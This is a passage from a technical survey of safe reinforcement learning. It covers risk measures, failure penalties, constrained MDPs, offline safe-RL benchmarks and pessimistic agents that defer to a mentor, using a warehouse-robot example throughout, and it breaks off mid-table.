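| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO, optimizes the mean | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| TD3+BC, optimizes the mean | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |

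In the currency task, reweighting doubled the score in the worst 10% of runs but lowered the mean by about a fifth. In the HIV task, RAMBO did almost as well as 1R2R on both measures without optimizing for the worst runs. Rigter and colleagues also tested walking robots in gusts of wind, where a fall ends the run. On one dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, 1R2R scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of runs and TD3+BC scored 60.2. How well a method learns from a particular dataset can matter more than whether it optimizes the worst runs or the average.

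### Too few runs in the tail

In a log of 1,000 edge trips, only ten are in the worst 1%, and on average one of them is a fall. The estimated CVaR at that level is 9 with no falls, −1.9 with one and −12.8 with two. The estimated mean changes much less, from 9 to 8.89 to 8.78. Lowering the level makes a fall count for more, but it magnifies the sampling error by the same factor.

This may explain why optimizing the worst runs doesn't always improve them most. On both cheetah datasets, O-RAAC did better in the worst 10% of runs when it trained on the worst 25% than when it trained on the worst 10% (252 against 214, and 695 against 595), although the reverse was true for the other two robots. Ma and colleagues found that optimizing CVaR directly could make training unstable, and suggest that the higher variance of CVaR estimates is the cause. On about half of their datasets with random penalties,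 the version of CODAC that optimized the mean did better in the worst runs than the version that optimized CVaR.

Newer work addresses the choice of objective more than the shortage of data. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) point out that O-RAAC and CODAC choose each action by the worst 10% of futures from the current state, which in general optimizes neither static nor nested CVaR. Their method optimizes static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the return's quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. One example mixes CVaR with the mean, so that good runs still count. The method alternates between improving the policy for a fixed function of the return and updating that function to fit the policy's new return distribution. They report that it outperforms earlier risk-sensitive methods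 both online and offline.

Penalizing the whole distribution can also worsen results when only the mean matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) replaced a CQL penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty in a program that schedules jobs. The average gap, which measures how far the schedules fall short, grew by 1.59% at the best setting and by 2% to 5.3% at other moderate settings.

### Delays and disasters in the same tail

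A high CVaR limits the probability of catastrophe more strictly than a high mean does. In the warehouse, a 5% CVaR of at least 8 means at most one fall in 2,180 trips on average. But even the policy with the highest CVaR may not reach 8.

Suppose pallets block the long route on 5% of trips, and the delay reduces the return from 8 to 5. No trip on this route ends in a fall, but the worst 5% are all late deliveries, so its CVaR is 5. The edge route, with one fall per 1,000 trips, has a CVaR of 6.82. The robot takes the edge route because the objective averages the whole tail, and one fall among the 50 worst trips lowers that average less than 50 delays do.

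## Large penalties and absorbing failure states

The robot that maximized CVaR and took the edge route to avoid the pallets would go the long way if a fall returned less than −191 points instead of −100. On the dry floor without the pallets, even a robot that maximizes mean return would avoid the edge if a fall returned less than −991. A designer might therefore keep the usual objective and make the penalty for disaster very large. In a deterministic environment, this works for every disaster the designer has listed. When outcomes depend on chance, the necessary penalty can become enormous, and in some problems no penalty is large enough.

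### Viable states

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties in deterministic systems, where each action has only one possible result. It calls a state viable if some way of acting from there avoids failure forever, and the viability kernel is the set of all viable states. A robot with two wheels over the stairwell is no longer in a viable state, so a rule that forbids only the fall would apply too late to prevent it.

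Their theorem assumes that a system that leaves the viability kernel fails within some fixed time. Any penalty above a finite threshold then ensures that every optimal policy starting in a viable state avoids failure and achieves as high a return as any policy that never fails. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value of a viable state has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the penalty. A policy that leaves the kernel incurs the penalty within the fixed time, and a large enough penalty pushes its return below that bound.

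The penalty needed to prevent failure grows exponentially with the delay before failure, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time, and a reward t units ahead is multiplied by e^(−t). From the near end, driving to safety returns about −0.99 and a fall lasting one unit returns 0.63, so without a penalty the robot jumps. A penalty above 4.4 for hitting the ground makes driving to safety the better choice. If the fall lasts five units, the penalty has to exceed 295.

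The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the ordinary rewards. In another example, a satellite with a small thruster must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching a stable orbit, any failure penalty above zero is enough. A seemingly harmless change, rewarding the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, raises the necessary failure penalty to 111 because the satellite can now collect rewards on its way to failure. If the designer instead penalizes high speeds, the necessary failure penalty is 136.

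### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives a simple formula for the threshold. The formula applies to deterministic environments where an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does next. Failure states are absorbing (the agent never leaves them) and give a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

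At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then pays C forever. Its return is at most

( r_max·(1−γ^H) − C·γ^H ) / (1−γ).

A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, which returns at least r_min/(1−γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1−γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

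The table shows the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps before failure (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 8 × 10²² | 151 | 0.65 |

The agent receives a penalty of 0.11 at every step forever, so with γ = 0.99 it is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 points on failing. For a delay of 500 steps, the equivalent single penalty is about 15,100 points.

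The paper extends the guarantee to an agent that has to learn a model of the environment. For each action, the model gives a set of possible next states, and the agent assumes the worst of them. This is again pessimism about return, combined with a penalty large enough to make failure the worst possible future. But the guarantee doesn't cover the program that the paper tests, which averages over several models instead because assuming the worst was too conservative and harmed exploration. On four simulated robots, the program still got returns similar to or better than those of several other safe-RL methods, with a fraction of their safety violations.

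### When chance plays a part

Massiani and colleagues prove nothing about stochastic systems, but they expect their result to carry over if the agent has a set of states where it can remain despite any disturbance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses the largest such set. It requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and describes this as a limiting case in which failure has an infinite penalty.

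With finitely many states and actions, a finite penalty is enough to rule out risky policies, provided that some policy carries no risk. The number of deterministic policies is then finite, so one of the risky ones has the smallest discounted probability of failure, ρ. A penalty larger than the greatest possible gain in return divided by ρ makes every risky policy worse than the safe one. If the gain is 1 point and ρ is one in a million, the penalty has to exceed a million points.

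With a continuous range of actions, there may be no smallest nonzero risk. Suppose a robot can choose any speed v between 0 and 1 for each trip, earns v points, and falls with probability v². If it loses M points when it falls, its expected return is v − Mv², which is highest at v = 1/(2M). At that speed, the robot falls on average once in 40,000 trips with M = 100, and once in 4 million with M = 1,000. No finite penalty makes the robot stand still, which is the only way to avoid falls entirely.

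Discounting can also make an agent prefer certain failure later to a small risk of failure now. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of immediate failure and is safe afterwards, while another leads to certain failure after 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted weight of the certain failure is 0.0066, compared with 0.01 for the immediate risk. A large failure penalty therefore makes the agent choose the second action, and increasing the penalty strengthens that preference.

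*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* sketches a stochastic version of its threshold in an appendix. An action is unsafe if it carries an unavoidable failure risk of at least p, and every unsafe action must cause failure within H steps with probability at least q. The derivation needs qγ^H to be larger than p, but the appendix also states that q can't exceed p, so no value of C satisfies the inequality when rewards are between 0 and 1. The approach works if unsafe actions are much riskier than safe ones. For example, with γ = 0.99, C = 1.3 is enough if p is 1% and every unsafe action has at least a 50% chance of causing failure within ten steps.

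Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when every policy carries some risk, and they recommend limiting the risk instead. They also show that a penalty can't reliably replace such a limit. In their example, the best policy within the limit takes a rewarding but fatal action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, any frequency is optimal.

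### The Minmax penalty

A designer can also aim for the lowest probability of failure that the environment allows, a weaker requirement than zero risk. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that achieves this whatever the task's rewards. It bounds this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is roughly the longest time the agent may take to reach an end state. The controllability K (C in the paper) is roughly the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

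A riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min)·D in reward, and it raises the probability of failure by at least K. A penalty larger than

(r_max − r_min)·D/K

therefore outweighs any possible gain. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter of 100 steps, this is 100 points if the agent fully controls whether it fails. It is 100,000 points if its choices may change the probability by only one in 1,000. Finding the exact Minmax penalty is NP-hard, so the practical versions estimate it.

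The latest version of this work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), has the agent track the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. The difference between them is the penalty for an unsafe transition. The method works with any RL algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In experiments, agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control tasks.

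In the 2024 version, an agent on a grid with lava learned either a short path or a longer, safer one, depending on how often it slipped. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, the agent learned safer policies than the comparison methods did, and still completed the tasks when doing so did not compromise safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that earlier work usually allows a substantial total cost, such as 25, and that its methods generally fail to minimize the probability of failure when the limit is zero.

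The simple rule may set the penalty too low for rare disasters, because a difference between values doesn't directly include the division by K. On the dry warehouse floor, if the estimated values run from 0 to 9, the penalty is 9 points, but the robot would need a penalty of 991 points to avoid the edge. The estimated penalty could rise if the robot also learned very low values for states in which a fall is already under way.

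### When failing pays

Many simulators end the episode when the agent fails, which amounts to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. If ordinary rewards are negative, failing can give a higher return than completing the task. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point per step to encourage speed, the bench is 12 steps away and the stairwell is 3 steps away. Delivering the box returns −12 and falling down the stairs returns −3, so the robot learns to fall down the stairs.

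The threshold for C depends on the level of the ordinary rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11. If the designer subtracts 1 from every ordinary reward, C has to exceed 1.11. In a task that never ended, this subtraction would not change the best policy.

Designers often avoid the problem with an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step without failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* removed this bonus from its tasks because the bonus builds part of the safety objective into the reward. An ordinary return maximizer can therefore look more careful on the standard versions of such tasks than it would without the bonus.

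### Large penalties in training

The theorems apply to an agent that has already found the optimal policy. Finding that policy is harder with a large penalty. In the experiments with simulated robots, raising C led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots learned the task more slowly. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

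They also leave open whether their theorem holds when a neural network estimates the values. In theory, the penalty does not affect the values of viable states. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so a very low value at the bottom of the stairwell can lower the estimates for a safe aisle beside it. The aisle's high value can also raise the estimate for the edge.

Standard training code can greatly shrink a large penalty. DeepMind clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 when training its early Atari-playing agents, which stabilized learning across games, but clipping also turns a penalty of 1,000 into a penalty of 1. Dividing every reward by 1,000 instead preserves the ratios, but it shrinks the difference between an 8-point route and a 9-point route to 0.001, which the network's errors can easily hide. Some programs divide rewards by a running estimate of the spread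 of returns and then clip the result, so the penalty the agent receives may be far below the threshold the designer calculated.

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The agent then becomes worse at estimating where it can still avoid failure, which eventually makes it less safe.

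A penalty also applies only to the failures that somebody has listed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that the engineer can specify every unsafe state, though not the states that lead to them. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that might fall over, but much less so for an agent with internet access. MOReL needs no such list because its HALT state penalizes everything unfamiliar. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) doesn't need one either. It considers it possible for rewards to drop to a large negative value −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of new schemes that might lead to −L.

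### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

Even if training worked perfectly, there would still be a dispute about whether a single number can represent a catastrophe. The reward hypothesis, due to the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that this is true exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

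- Completeness means that, of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity rules out preferences that go in a circle.
- Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom concerns time and determines the discount factor. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that representing some rational preferences requires a multiplier on later rewards as well as the rewards themselves.

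Anyone who accepts these axioms can account for a catastrophe by giving it the right penalty, without a separate objective. Suppose the warehouse owner would accept the edge route only if fewer than one trip in 100,000 ended in a fall. At exactly that rate, the owner is indifferent between the edge and a certain 8 points, so a fall must be worth −99,991 points. With this penalty, maximizing expected return also makes the trade-off the owner wants at every other fall rate. An additional safety rule could only make the robot depart from the owner's preferences.

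Critics of this view often reject continuity. Somebody who thinks no saving in delivery time could justify any added chance of killing a person has no break-even rate, so no finite penalty represents their preferences. Bowling and colleagues note that the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in the 1950s to allow for utilities with several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to MDPs, with AI safety in mind. It ranks policies lexicographically, first by the probability of staying safe and then, among equally safe policies, by expected reward. In one example, the agent gives up a high reward from one starting point to take a safer path. From another starting point, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward.

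Under absolute priority for safety, the reward would almost never affect the choice of action, because two actions are seldom exactly equally safe. If every delivery carried a one-in-a-billion risk and staying parked carried none, the robot would stay parked. People who drive to work accept a small chance of a fatal crash for an ordinary gain, which suggests that they have a break-even rate, even if they would be reluctant to state it.

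The two views also lead to the same policies more often than the dispute suggests. In a problem with finitely many states and actions and no discounting of failures, a large enough penalty selects the most rewarding of the safest policies, as a lexicographic objective does. The views differ for the robot that can choose any speed, which stands still if avoiding failure has absolute priority but moves slowly forward under any finite penalty.

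A limit on the failure rate conflicts with the axioms in another way, by violating independence. Suppose the owner allows at most one fall per 1,000 trips. This rules out a plan that earns 9 points per trip but has one fall in 500 trips, so the owner prefers a plan that earns 8 points with no falls. If a coin toss decides between the two plans before each trip, the combined rate is one fall per 1,000 trips, which is allowed, and the average is 8.5 points. The owner therefore prefers the coin toss to the safe plan, which violates independence because the owner prefers the safe plan to the risky one. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that such goals can also violate continuity. A defender of expected utility can reply that the fault lies with the limit, which makes a rate just above one in 1,000 unacceptable but puts no penalty on a rate just below it.

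Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness instead. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, but a reward function forces a comparison. A warehouse owner may not be able to say how many late deliveries are as bad as a crushed foot. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers be aware of what they give up by using a single reward, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

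A suitable reward function may also exist without anyone being able to find it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that, for any deterministic, memoryless policy, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is enough to make that policy optimal. But writing down this reward function requires already knowing the safe policy.

The expected-utility argument is sound if the owner has a break-even rate and the agent knows the true probabilities. But when a fall scores −99,991 points, an error of one in 100,000 in the estimated fall rate changes the value of the edge route by one point, which is the entire difference between the two routes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trips without a fall, regardless of the size of the penalty.

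## Constraints on failure: average cost, probability and zero violations

An owner who can't say how many points a fall is worth may still be able to say how often falls are acceptable. The constrained MDP, whose standard treatment is Eitan Altman's work from the 1990s, uses that figure directly, as a limit κ on the total cost of a run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

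max over π of E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

where R is the total reward of a run and C its total cost. The limit applies to the average cost, so runs without violations can offset a run with many.

### What an average allows

Suppose each run of the warehouse robot is a shift of several thousand steps. Each step in a marked strip beside the stairwell has a cost of 1, and the average cost per shift must not exceed 10. One policy spends ten steps in the strip on every shift. Another stays out of the strip on 99 shifts in 100 and spends 1,000 steps there on the remaining one. Both have an average cost of 10, so both satisfy the constraint.

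A chance constraint instead limits the probability of any violation, P(C > 0) ≤ δ. With δ = 1%, the policy that enters the strip on every shift fails this constraint, and the other policy satisfies it. A zero-violation constraint requires C = 0 on every run, which rules out both policies. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) study a limit on the expected total, which they call a soft constraint, and distinguish it from a hard constraint, which bans violations at every step.

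If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, C can only be 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of failure. A limit of 0.001 means that at most one run in 1,000 ends in a fall. A designer can get the same result without ending the run by assigning a cost of 1 to only the first violation, if the state records whether one has happened.

This equality doesn't hold when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost, a policy can fail on every run and still meet the limit, as long as it never fails before step 459. The equality also doesn't hold when every violation adds to the cost. Under a limit of 25 violations per run, which is typical of simulated tasks, a policy can commit some on every run. If each violation costs at least 1, the probability of any violation can't exceed the average cost, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%.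 A limit of 1 or more doesn't restrict the probability.

### Lagrangian methods and their oscillations

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to put a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and let the algorithm find the right price:

1. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the policy's average cost per run.
3. Change the price to max(0, λ + η·(average cost − κ)), where η is a step size, and return to step 1.

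The multiplier λ increases while the policy's average cost is above the limit and decreases while it is below. On the dry warehouse floor, with one fall per 1,000 edge trips, suppose that a fall has a cost of 1 instead of reducing the reward. The edge route then earns one point more than the long route, and the owner allows one fall in 2,000 trips. The robot prefers the edge as long as λ is below 1,000. If λ starts at 100 and each update changes it by 200, the robot takes the edge until λ reaches 1,100. It then takes the long route, which lowers λ to 900, so it returns to the edge and keeps switching routes after every update.

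Averaged over training, the robot falls exactly as often as the owner allows, but the policy it has when training stops either falls twice as often as permitted or gives up a point on every trip. As in Massiani and colleagues' example, the best policy within the limit is a random mixture that no penalty for falling reliably produces.

Slow learning makes the swings wider. The penalty weight keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, so it peaks at that point and the policy keeps becoming more cautious. Liu and colleagues dampen the swings with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current excess of cost over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

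Xu and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian policy satisfies the limit only asymptotically. Swings during offline training hurt nobody, but the learner can't make new trips to measure the cost in step 2. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that biased cost estimates distort the updates to the Lagrange multiplier and lead to unsafe or overly cautious policies. If the robot estimates one fall in 5,000 trips on the edge route but the true rate is one in 1,000, the multiplier drops to zero and stays there. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, add that the reward estimate, the cost estimate and the policy depend on one another during training, so small errors can grow.

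### Counting unfamiliar actions as unsafe

An obvious offline approach is to combine a cost limit with a rule that keeps the policy close to the behavior in the logged data. Xu and colleagues show that the limit and the rule can conflict. If half of a driving dataset comes from reckless drivers, a policy that stays close to the data will drive recklessly part of the time. Removing the reckless runs would also remove the parts of them where the driving was fast but safe.

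Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) drops the closeness rule. It first trains a network on the logged actions to recognize unfamiliar ones, and raises the estimated future cost of those unfamiliar actions above the limit. It then estimates rewards, but counts the future reward after an action as zero if the action's estimated cost exceeds the limit. Finally, it trains the policy to choose actions with a high estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit.

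A value of zero deters the agent only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. The test also rejects every unfamiliar action, even a harmless one, but with a limit of 10 it accepts a familiar action that leads to nine expected violations.

### Pessimism about cost as well as reward

*Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) uses confidence bounds for both reward and cost. Its algorithm, Safe-DPVI, limits the policy's expected cost to τ in every state and at every step, rather than over a whole run. If the cost is the chance of a catastrophe at that step, a τ of one in 10,000 keeps the chance of catastrophe over a 100-step run to at most about 1%.

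The algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated cost and allows only choices whose expected cost, including the margin, is at most τ. It also always allows one policy already known to be safe. Among the allowed choices, it takes the one with the highest cautious estimate of reward, as the pessimistic algorithm PEVI does.

Amani and Yang prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the resulting policy meets the limit everywhere. Its suboptimality is at most a sum of the uncertainties along a path, each multiplied by

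α = 2 + 2H/(τ − τ₀),

where H is the number of steps and τ₀ is the highest expected cost of the known safe policy at that step. The path is that of the best safe policy or of the known one, whichever gives the larger sum. In PEVI the multiplier is 2. With 100 steps, τ = 0.01 and τ₀ = 0.005, it is 40,002, so the guarantee on return becomes very weak when the limit is tight. The theorem doesn't cover τ = 0, because the known policy has to be strictly below the limit.

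The safety guarantee does not include this multiplier. The guarantee helps in the earlier example, where LCB picked the risky action after 500 records of each action and no disasters. Suppose a disaster has a cost of 1 and the limit is one disaster per 2,000 uses. With 95% confidence, 500 records without a disaster show only that the rate is below about six in 1,000, so Safe-DPVI rejects the risky action however high its reward. It would reject the safe action for the same reason if nobody had designated it safe in advance.

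### FISOR's feasible region

Zheng and colleagues aim for zero violations. They explain that setting the limit on expected cost to zero doesn't work in practice because a learned estimate of a nonnegative quantity is almost never exactly zero. They instead use a method called FISOR to look for the viable states, which they call feasible.

It uses a score h(s) that is negative in a safe state and positive in a violation. The value of a state is the highest score the agent will meet from there on, under the policy that keeps this highest score as low as possible. A state is feasible if its value is at most 0. To learn this from a log, FISOR repeats the update

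Q(s,a) ← (1−γ)·h(s) + γ·max( h(s), V(s′) ),

where V(s′) approximates the lowest Q-value among the logged actions at the next state.

Inside the feasible region, FISOR copies logged actions that keep the agent there, giving more weight to those with high rewards. Outside it, FISOR ignores reward and favours actions that minimise the worst future violation. When Zheng and colleagues removed this second objective, the cost on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards rose from 0.33 times the limit to 5.46 times. In use, the policy draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one that looks safest.

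The learned region is less strict than its definition. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows Zheng and colleagues in scoring safe states −1 and violations 25. With γ = 0.99, a state from which a violation is certain in t steps therefore has a value of −1 + 26·0.99ᵗ. This is below zero if the violation is 325 or more steps away, so the state counts as feasible even though a violation is certain.

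The rule is weaker still when transitions are random. The update fits an average over next states, so an action with a one-off probability p of immediate violation gets a value of about −1 + 25.7p and counts as feasible unless p exceeds 3.9%. The edge route's risk of one fall in 1,000 trips is well below that threshold.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Most offline methods of this kind report results on DSRL, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues. It contains more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine driving tasks from MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues trained safe-RL agents under many cost limits and merged the resulting runs to produce varied data.

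The main safety measure is normalized cost, which is the average cost per episode divided by the limit. A policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Liu and colleagues used limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks. They averaged results over the three limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes for each.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
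|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all runs | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Copy only runs within the limit | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag (Lagrangian) | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| CDT (predicts actions from target reward and cost) | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

*Average normalized reward and cost; a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.*

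Copying the runs that stayed within the limit was the only method in the table with an average cost below 1 in all three groups. The Lagrangian method's cost was two to three times the limit. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on one task in which a car presses buttons, but almost zero in MetaDrive, where it earned less than the worst run used to set the reward scale.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR under stricter limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. It was the only method in their comparison to stay within the limit on all 26 tasks. In October 2025, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* still described it as the state of the art for strict limits.

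Several methods from autumn 2026 are competitive with it or better. Hu and colleagues combine a sequence model like CDT with learned reward and cost estimates, and report consistently better results than earlier methods across 38 tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) learns by imitation from ten high-reward runs, ten safe runs and the remaining unlabelled runs, and meets the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL learns a feasible region, as FISOR does, but runs about 12 times faster and often earns more reward.

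*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, the method with the lowest costs. MoViL starts with all states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which the logged actions seldom lead back into the remaining set. The policy imitates the best low-cost runs, and a second network checks each action before the robot takes it. The average cost over the 17 tasks is between 0.3 and 0.4 per run. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, violations could still occur in more than 30% of runs.

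### Which methods reach zero

| Method | Tasks tested | Cost limit | Highest normalized cost | Tasks with a reported cost of 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 10 or 5 | 0.89 | 7 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 or 5 | 0.94 | 10 |
| MoViL | 17 | 10 | 0.11 | 5 |

Each figure comes from 60 test episodes per task, 20 for each of three separately trained policies. A cost of 0.00 is rounded, so with a limit of 10 it could include two violations in the 60 episodes. Even with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% per episode for the three policies together and 14% for any one of them.

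FISOR and FOCAL reached a cost of 0.00 only on tasks that involve running, circling or keeping below a speed limit, and never in traffic or among scattered hazards. MoViL reached 0.00 on two of the easiest driving tasks. A low cost can also mean that the robot hardly does anything. For example, FISOR had no recorded violations on the swimming task, but its reward was slightly negative.

Averages can hide a bad policy as well. On one of the car tasks, FOCAL's normalized cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three policies. Since costs can't be negative, one policy must have had nearly twice the permitted cost and the other two almost none. Keswani and colleagues state that the benchmark limits average cost per episode, not violations in individual states, and that their filter reduces violations without eliminating them.

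Results also vary between laboratories. Zheng and colleagues reported an average cost of about 1.25 per run for FISOR on an easy road with dense traffic, but Wang and Zhang measured 12.6 when they tested the same method.

### Cost estimates from logs with few failures

A learned constraint protects only against failures that the learner can estimate. Liu and colleagues note that a small bias in the estimated values rarely matters much in ordinary offline RL, but that the same bias can make a policy unsafe or too conservative when there is a cost threshold.

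DSRL is a relatively easy test in this respect because its logs contain many violations. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a policy that copied all the data had an average cost of about 60 per run in Safety-Gymnasium. Such data gives a cost network thousands of examples of what to avoid. Logs from a hospital or a warehouse would contain far fewer, because the operators would shut the system down long before it committed that many violations.

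Wang and Zhang offer the best evidence that a learned region can be accurate. They prove that MoViL's region contains only viable states if the environment is deterministic and the network's errors are small enough. They also compared the region with a numerical solution for a simulated car that steers around a round obstacle. MoViL classified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe. FISOR classified none of them as safe, but it rejected 5.5% of the safe states. However, the log had 200,000 transitions, many of which started near the obstacle with random steering, so near misses and collisions were common.

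The proof doesn't apply in a random environment. MoViL keeps a state if the logged actions there have an estimated chance of at least 10% of a safe continuation. In a deterministic environment this shows that a safe action exists, but in a random one the only available action could fail nine times in ten. The later check on individual actions requires an estimated 99% chance, so an action that ends in a fall once in 1,000 uses still passes, even if the estimate is perfect.

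Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, rely less on a learned cost. Their program ranks whole runs by apparent safety, and a person judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs went over budget. If the sample supports it, the procedure certifies with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected runs are over budget. Otherwise, it issues no certificate. It certified the selected runs on four of 15 tasks. Policies that copied the selected runs stayed within budget on 12 tasks, including some without a certificate, but the certificate covers only the training data, not the policy. A much stricter certificate would need many more judgments. Even if all 200 runs were within budget, they would show with 90% confidence only that no more than about 1.1% of runs in the log are over budget.

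## Agents that treat every unprecedented event as a possible disaster

Penalties, cost limits and filtered logs all require that someone can recognize a failure. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent for failures that nobody has listed or recorded. It assumes that any event that has never happened before might end all reward forever, and it hands control to a trusted person when every option carries that risk.

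### How the agent decides

The agent acts in one long run with no resets. Situations need not recur, and mistakes may be permanent. The agent considers a list of world-models, each of which uses the full history and the next action to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each world-model ν starts with a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. After every observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the models that predicted best. The updated weights are called the posterior.

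The agent also has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent relies on the mentor instead of running dangerous experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
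2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of the kept models predicts. It selects the policy for which this worst case is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the return that this mentor would get in this world.
4. It lets the mentor act if that return exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst case is 0.

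For example, suppose the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the mentor would get 0.9 and the agent's own worst case is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 20%.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.8 per trip by the long route, and nobody has driven along the edge. The robot assigns a weight of 0.90 to a world where driving along the edge is harmless and gives a reward of 0.9, 0.08 to a world where it ends all reward, and 0.02 to a world where all reward stops now whatever the robot does. Returns are scaled so that a steady reward of 0.8 has a value of 0.8. The table leaves out the random draw in steps 3 and 4.

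| β | Worlds kept | Worst case, long route | Worst case, edge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | harmless edge | 0.8 | 0.9 | edge |
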